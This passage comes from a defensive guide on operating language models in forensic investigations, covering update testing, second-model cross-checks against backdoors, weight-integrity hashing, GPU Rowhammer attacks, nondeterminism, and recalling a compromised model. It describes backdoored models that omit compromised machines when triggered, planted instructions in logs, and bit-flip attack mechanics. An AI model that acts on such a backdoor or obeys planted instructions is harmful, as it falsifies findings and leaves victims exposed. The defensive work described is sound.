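Suppose that 22 of 300 cases are newly wrong and 10 are newly right. If the versions were equally good, each of these 32 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The sign test calculates how often 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10:

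p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,10)] ÷ 2³² ≈ 0.050

Here C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 32, and the factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty, which is fairly good evidence that the new version is worse. If the old version got 270 cases right and the new one 258, a test that compared only these totals and ignored the pairing would make the evidence look weaker, with a p-value of about 0.13.

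The team should not treat 0.05 as a border between safe and unsafe, because the p-value does not measure how serious the new mistakes are. Someone has to read all 22. If they all involve one log format, the cause may be a setting that staff can correct. A single new mistake in which the model followed a planted instruction is a good reason to reject the update, whatever the overall statistics.

Results can also change by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Running the old version twice shows how many cases change without an update, and repeating each case several times reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. The team has to allow for the number of comparisons it makes. If it tests each of the five parts separately at the 0.05 level, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.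 It helps to decide beforehand which results will block the update.

### Running a second model on the same evidence

A second, unrelated model can catch mistakes that the acceptance test was not designed to find. If an intruder's trigger makes the first model leave a machine out of its report, a second model without that backdoor should still include the machine. Investigators then compare the two reports and check any differences against the original logs. Unlike the acceptance test, this check uses the real evidence, which includes any trigger the intruder left there.

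Some runtimes use a small draft model to propose the next few words, which the main model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the rejection rate to detect backdoors, because the main model rejects many more proposals when a trigger activates its backdoor. In the paper's main experiments, at most 0.3 per cent of triggered inputs looked normal because the backdoor had failed to activate. Most false alarms came from short answers. The method may fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, since the main model would then accept its malicious proposals.

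The second model therefore has to be unrelated to the first. Two quantized copies of GLM-5.2 share its weights, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers may behave similarly. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had even stronger biases than the original. Choosing models with different developers and base models reduces the risk of shared flaws but does not remove it, because both developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

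The benefit of using two models depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of compromised machines. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.25 per cent of those machines. If the second model misses half of the machines that the first one misses, both will miss 2.5 per cent. A team can estimate this overlap by counting the cases that both models get wrong in its acceptance test. The estimate covers ordinary mistakes but cannot reveal a shared backdoor.

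Cross-checking adds work because the second model needs its own signature checks, scans and tests, and investigators have to look into false findings from both models. The team can run the models one after the other on the same host, so it may not need another server. It should not give the second model the first one's report, because the report might lead the second model to repeat the same omission. If time is short, the team can use the second model only for the machines that the first one classified as clean.

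Both models may still follow the same hostile instruction if an intruder writes it openly in a log. An ordinary text search is a useful third check because it does not interpret instructions. It can list every machine that contacted a known hostile address, so investigators can look into why any are missing from both reports.

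## Putting an update into service, and changing models during an investigation

A version that passes its tests in the staging area has to replace one that investigators may be using. A careless change can mix results from two model versions in one report, or leave the team without a working model during an incident.

### Promotion step by step

Suppose version 7 of a model package is in service and version 8 has passed its tests. Promotion then goes as follows:

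1. The tester completes the approval record. Besides the publisher, commit and test results, it gives the reason for the update, the digest of the runtime's container image, the loading settings, any known weaknesses, and the faults that would make the team go back to version 7.
2. Two people approve the package. The second recomputes the digests and reads the failed test cases, because a second signature adds little if the signer relies on the first person's word.
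3. The package crosses the one-way link. The receiving machine checks both signatures and the version number, then writes the files to a new folder and leaves version 7 untouched.
4. The model host recomputes every file's digest and compares it with the signed manifest.
5. Investigators try version 8 beside version 7.
6. The receiving machine makes version 8 the current version, and staff restart the runtime.
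7. The team keeps version 7 ready for reversion.

The trial in step 5 can use real evidence, which the staging area never holds. Both versions read the same logs, and version 8's answers go into a separate folder so that nobody cites them by mistake. A finished case is the best starting point, because investigators already know what the model should find. Few teams have enough graphics memory to load two large models at once, so the host can run version 7 during the day and repeat the day's requests with version 8 overnight.

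The switch should be atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all. A pointer file in the model store can list the current package, template, runtime image and settings. To switch, the receiving machine writes a new pointer file and renames it over the old one. On Linux, renaming a file within one file system is atomic, so the host reads either the old pointer or the new one. But the runtime still has version 7 in memory, so staff let its current requests finish, restart it and confirm the version in its start-up log.

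The team reverts using the same pointer, restoring the old package, template, runtime and settings together, because restoring only the weights could create an untested combination. The rollback check will refuse version 7 unless the key holders approve it again. They can sign that approval in advance to save time at night, but an attacker who obtained it could force the team back to the old version, so it needs an early expiry date.

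An examiner may want to repeat a finding made with version 7 long after the team has stopped using it, and by then the publisher may have deleted the files. The team should therefore archive every version it uses and keep it for as long as it keeps the case records.

### Checking the files at every load

The check at import shows only that the files were correct on that day. A disk fault, an administrator or an intruder in the model store could change them later. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern who sabotaged internal models at the Chinese company ByteDance, and recommends checking a model regularly, ideally before every use.

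A check immediately before loading can still leave a gap like the one in Diffusers if the program reopens the file to load it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes the same problem between the processor and the graphics processor (GPU), where an attacker could alter weights after the processor checks them but before the GPU uses them.

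Hashing takes too little time to justify skipping it. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi hashed, GPT2-XL, occupied 8.6 gigabytes and took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a 500-gigabyte package would take about 25 minutes. Splitting the work evenly among 16 processor cores would cut this to about a minute and a half, if the disks could supply 5.3 gigabytes a second.

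Gan and Ghodsi's software, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive there. Its fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to speed up, and largest with SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. If the largest gain also applied to 500 gigabytes, hashing would take about six seconds. This extrapolates from a model that fits on one GPU, whereas a model like GLM-5.2 has to be spread over several.

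The host also has to read the files from disk, which takes 100 seconds at five gigabytes a second, regardless of GPU speed. Sentry's digest covers the weights as they are stored in GPU memory, so it will not match the file digests in a publisher's manifest. The team would have to compute the expected digest in the staging area and sign it, and do so again for each loading setting that changes the weights, such as quantization.

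Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, state that their method cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they give no measured times. Their estimates for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. They say SHA-256 takes several minutes for 100 gigabytes, but they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Hardware proof that nobody tampered with the check itself depends on Intel features that they list as future work.

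For now, an incident team can hash the files on the CPU whenever the runtime starts, which may be only once or twice in a case. Linux's dm-verity feature can also check each block of a read-only disk against a Merkle tree as the block is read, which closes the gap between checking a file and reading it. An intruder with full control of the host could defeat either method, so the receiving machine should also check the store regularly.

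### Changes in GPU memory

A file digest cannot detect a change to the copy of the weights in GPU memory. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks in a neighbouring row and a bit there flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They flipped eight bits in the four memory banks they tested.

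A single flipped bit in one weight reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. The flip changed the weight's highest exponent bit from 0 to 1. In a 16-bit floating-point weight, which has five exponent bits, this multiplies the value by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect. In a 4-bit GGUF copy, a flip in a code would change only one weight, and by a limited amount, but a flip in a block's scale could corrupt every weight in the block.

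The attacker had to run code on the same GPU, and the card's error-correcting code (ECC) had to be turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair small errors. On the A6000, ECC reduced available memory by about 6.5 per cent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

ECC is no longer a complete defence on the A6000. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) accessed the memory rows beside their target much more often than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in protection. With ECC off, this caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards. ECC can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte group and detect two, but if three flip, it may "correct" the group to a wrong value. With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. The researchers used such errors to give an ordinary program full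 control of the host computer.

Neither study flipped bits on the high-bandwidth memory cards it tested, and many large AI servers use this type of memory. The GPUThor attack also failed on the newer GDDR6 cards it was tested on. On present evidence, a team with a large server is at less risk than one that runs a smaller model on an affected workstation.

A model host should have no outside users, so an attacker would first need to get code running there, perhaps through a malicious package or a flaw in a log parser. An attacker who can do that has easier ways to falsify a finding than flipping bits in the weights. The greater danger is that code running under a restricted account could escape and take over the machine. Teams with affected cards should still turn ECC on and record its error count before and after each case. A sudden rise may indicate an attack, although Lin and colleagues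 warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

It is also sensible to ask the model a few questions with known answers at the start and end of each day. This would expose severe damage, but probably not a small change aimed at one kind of answer. Reloading the weights from checked files between cases removes any changes made to them in memory.

### When to change models in an open case

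When a case opens, the team should freeze the model version, template, runtime and settings. If the team analyses logs from half the servers with version 7 and the rest with version 8, a difference in the findings may come from the models instead of the intruder's actions.

A security fix justifies a change if the attacker's files can reach the flaw, as they can in an archive unpacker. A repair to a feature that the host doesn't use can wait until the case closes. Staff should replace only the faulty component and leave the weights and template alone. A new runtime can still change the model's answers, so they should repeat a sample of earlier requests and record exactly when they made the change. They can keep the old runtime image for later examination, but should run it only on an isolated machine.

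The team also has to change models if the current one refuses to process essential evidence or is found to be malicious. A higher benchmark score is a weaker reason to change. If a better model arrives halfway through a case, investigators can use it for a second reading of the evidence and keep the frozen version for the main analysis, so that earlier findings don't become harder to compare. A case that lasts many months may need a planned change of model, ideally just after an interim report. The team would then rerun the unresolved questions on the new version.

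### Why identical settings can give different answers

Another examiner should be able to follow the case record and reach the same finding, but a language model may produce different words even with the same settings. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models often select at random among likely tokens. The temperature setting controls this randomness. At zero, the model always selects the most probable token, but the output can still vary.

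They arise because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A GPU that repeats the same calculation normally gets exactly the same result. But a runtime processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. A colleague's request can therefore alter an investigator's answer even though no text passes between the two requests.

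The numerical change is tiny, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. If the model gives "malicious" a probability of 40.01 per cent and "benign" 39.99 per cent, a rounding difference could reverse their order, and the rest of the answer would then follow from "benign".

A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on vLLM and got 80 different answers. When the calculations did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent for that early implementation. It also describes the LLM-42 project, which makes only selected requests repeatable so that most work can run at nearly full speed. That would suit a team that needs exact repetition for only a few important findings.

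Hardware also affects the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Yuan and colleagues ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9 per cent. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the calculation, and those layers then gave identical results on three types of GPU. Other parts of the model may still give different results, and the experiments used one GPU at a time.

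They also found that some differences came from the prompt text rather than from arithmetic. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the model received different text on different days. This alone changed the number of prompts that appeared to diverge between GPUs by up to 37.6 per cent. An examiner who had only the investigator's question would not have known that the prompts differed.

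### What to record with each finding

The host should create a record automatically for every request, including those that find nothing.

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Package | Internal version, package digest, and any adapter |
| Prompt | The template's digest and the complete text the model received, including any date |
| Software | The digest of the runtime image and the driver version |
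| Hardware | The type and number of GPUs, and whether ECC was on |
| Settings | Quantization on loading, temperature, random seed, length limits and batch size |
| Evidence | The source file's digest and the lines or bytes the model read |
| Output | The complete answer, any tool calls, and the time |
| Human check | Who compared the finding with the original evidence, and the result |

These records belong in the case file, along with the host's other logs. The host should be able to add records to the file but not change existing ones. Otherwise, malicious code on the host could alter the records that investigators would need to assess the damage.

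For an important finding, the investigator can run the request alone at temperature zero and repeat it on the same host. If the wording still changes, the record should include both answers. An examiner with different hardware should expect the same conclusion, but not necessarily the same wording. The reference to the original evidence matters most because anyone can check it without a model, for example by reading the log entry that shows an account logged in at 03:12.

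### Recalling a model after two weeks

Suppose version 8 entered service on 1 June and read evidence from three cases. On 15 June, the team learns that it is malicious but does not yet know whether the fault is in its code, template or weights. Staff should first do the following:

1. Stop new requests and disconnect the host from the evidence, case files and model store. Leave it switched on until someone has copied its memory, which may contain traces of malicious code.
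2. Block version 8 on the receiving machine and every other host, but keep a copy for investigation.
3. Hold any unsent report that relies on version 8, and warn people who have already received one.
4. Move urgent work to a clean host with a model that does not share the suspected fault.

Version 7, the obvious replacement, may come from the same compromised publisher or contain the same template. If staff can't rule that out, they should use an unrelated model that has already passed the acceptance test. They should also check whether version 7 ran on the same runtime, since returning to it would not help if the malicious code was in the runtime.

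The next task is to establish what the host could have reached.

| Access from 1 to 15 June | What may have happened | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Protected copies of evidence | Malicious code read everything, including passwords | Revoke every exposed password or key that still works |
| Case files | The host left out findings or wrote false ones | Compare the findings with the original evidence |
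| Exported reports | Text or links carried hidden secrets | Review every export and contact recipients |
| Blocked network connections | Malicious code tried to contact its operator | Search the firewall's logs for attempts |
| Original evidence and model store | Nothing, if the access rules worked | Recompute the digests to confirm this |

If only the template or weights were malicious and the model could not run commands, the damage is probably limited to false findings and any data that left in exported reports. Until staff have confirmed this, they should assume that code ran on the host. If the host has one of the cards vulnerable to GPUThor, they can't rely on the runtime's restricted account to limit the damage. The host needs a clean rebuild, or replacement if staff suspect its firmware was compromised.

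Repeating all the work may take days. If version 8 ran for eight hours a day over 14 days, it did 112 hours of processing. A similar model on one host would need about four and two-thirds days to repeat this without a break. The team therefore has to choose what to run first:

1. Machines, accounts and files that version 8 classified as clean, especially if an investigator then stopped looking at them.
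2. Conclusions that led to an action, such as reconnecting a server or closing a case.
3. Findings that nobody had compared with the original evidence.
4. Findings that an investigator had already confirmed in the originals.

Staff should recheck the clean results first, because an intruder may still control a machine that the model missed. They should give the same evidence to the replacement model and, where possible, to an unrelated model, then check any important differences against the original evidence. A different answer does not prove that version 8 was attacked, since ordinary rounding or a difference between versions could also explain it.

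The case records make this order possible. Staff can select every request that used version 8's digest, then find the machines it labelled clean and the evidence it read. If they know the backdoor's trigger, they can also search the saved prompts for it and review the matching requests first. They should still review the other requests, because the model may respond to more than one trigger. Without these records, the team would have to reread all the evidence in all three cases and could not tell which conclusions depended on version 8.

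### Warning the update team without sending evidence

The update team needs to know about the compromise quickly so that it can block the package elsewhere and withdraw its approval. It does not need the prompt, the log or the malicious answer. It already has the untouched package in its archive, so the evidence side does not have to send back a copy.

A short form is enough for the first warning. It can offer 1,000 version numbers, eight reasons and four levels of urgency. That gives 32,000 possible messages, or about 15 bits of information, which is less than two ordinary text characters. Someone on the evidence side fills in the form by hand and reads it over the telephone to a known colleague, who types it into a separate system. Even if a host had falsified the form, it could hide almost nothing in it.

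The update team may later need details to reproduce the fault. An investigator can send a description that a colleague has reviewed, as for a new test case, and the team can try to trigger the same behaviour with an invented log. If the trigger came from the evidence, the reviewer has to decide whether it could identify the victim or contain a secret. A string that looks like a random session ID might be a working login token, so it should stay on the evidence side until investigators have ruled this out or revoked the token.

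Sometimes the fault will not appear in the archived package. If the digest of the copy on the host differs from the approved digest, someone changed the copy after promotion. The altered copy is then evidence of an intrusion on the evidence side and should stay there. The update team needs to know only that its package did not cause the fault.

The update team should agree the timing with the investigators before warning the publisher or the hub. A public report can protect other users, but the attacker may also learn from it that the team has found the model. If the team first revokes exposed passwords and disconnects affected machines, the attacker can do less with that warning. The team can then report the public package's name and digest and the invented test case, without mentioning the investigation.
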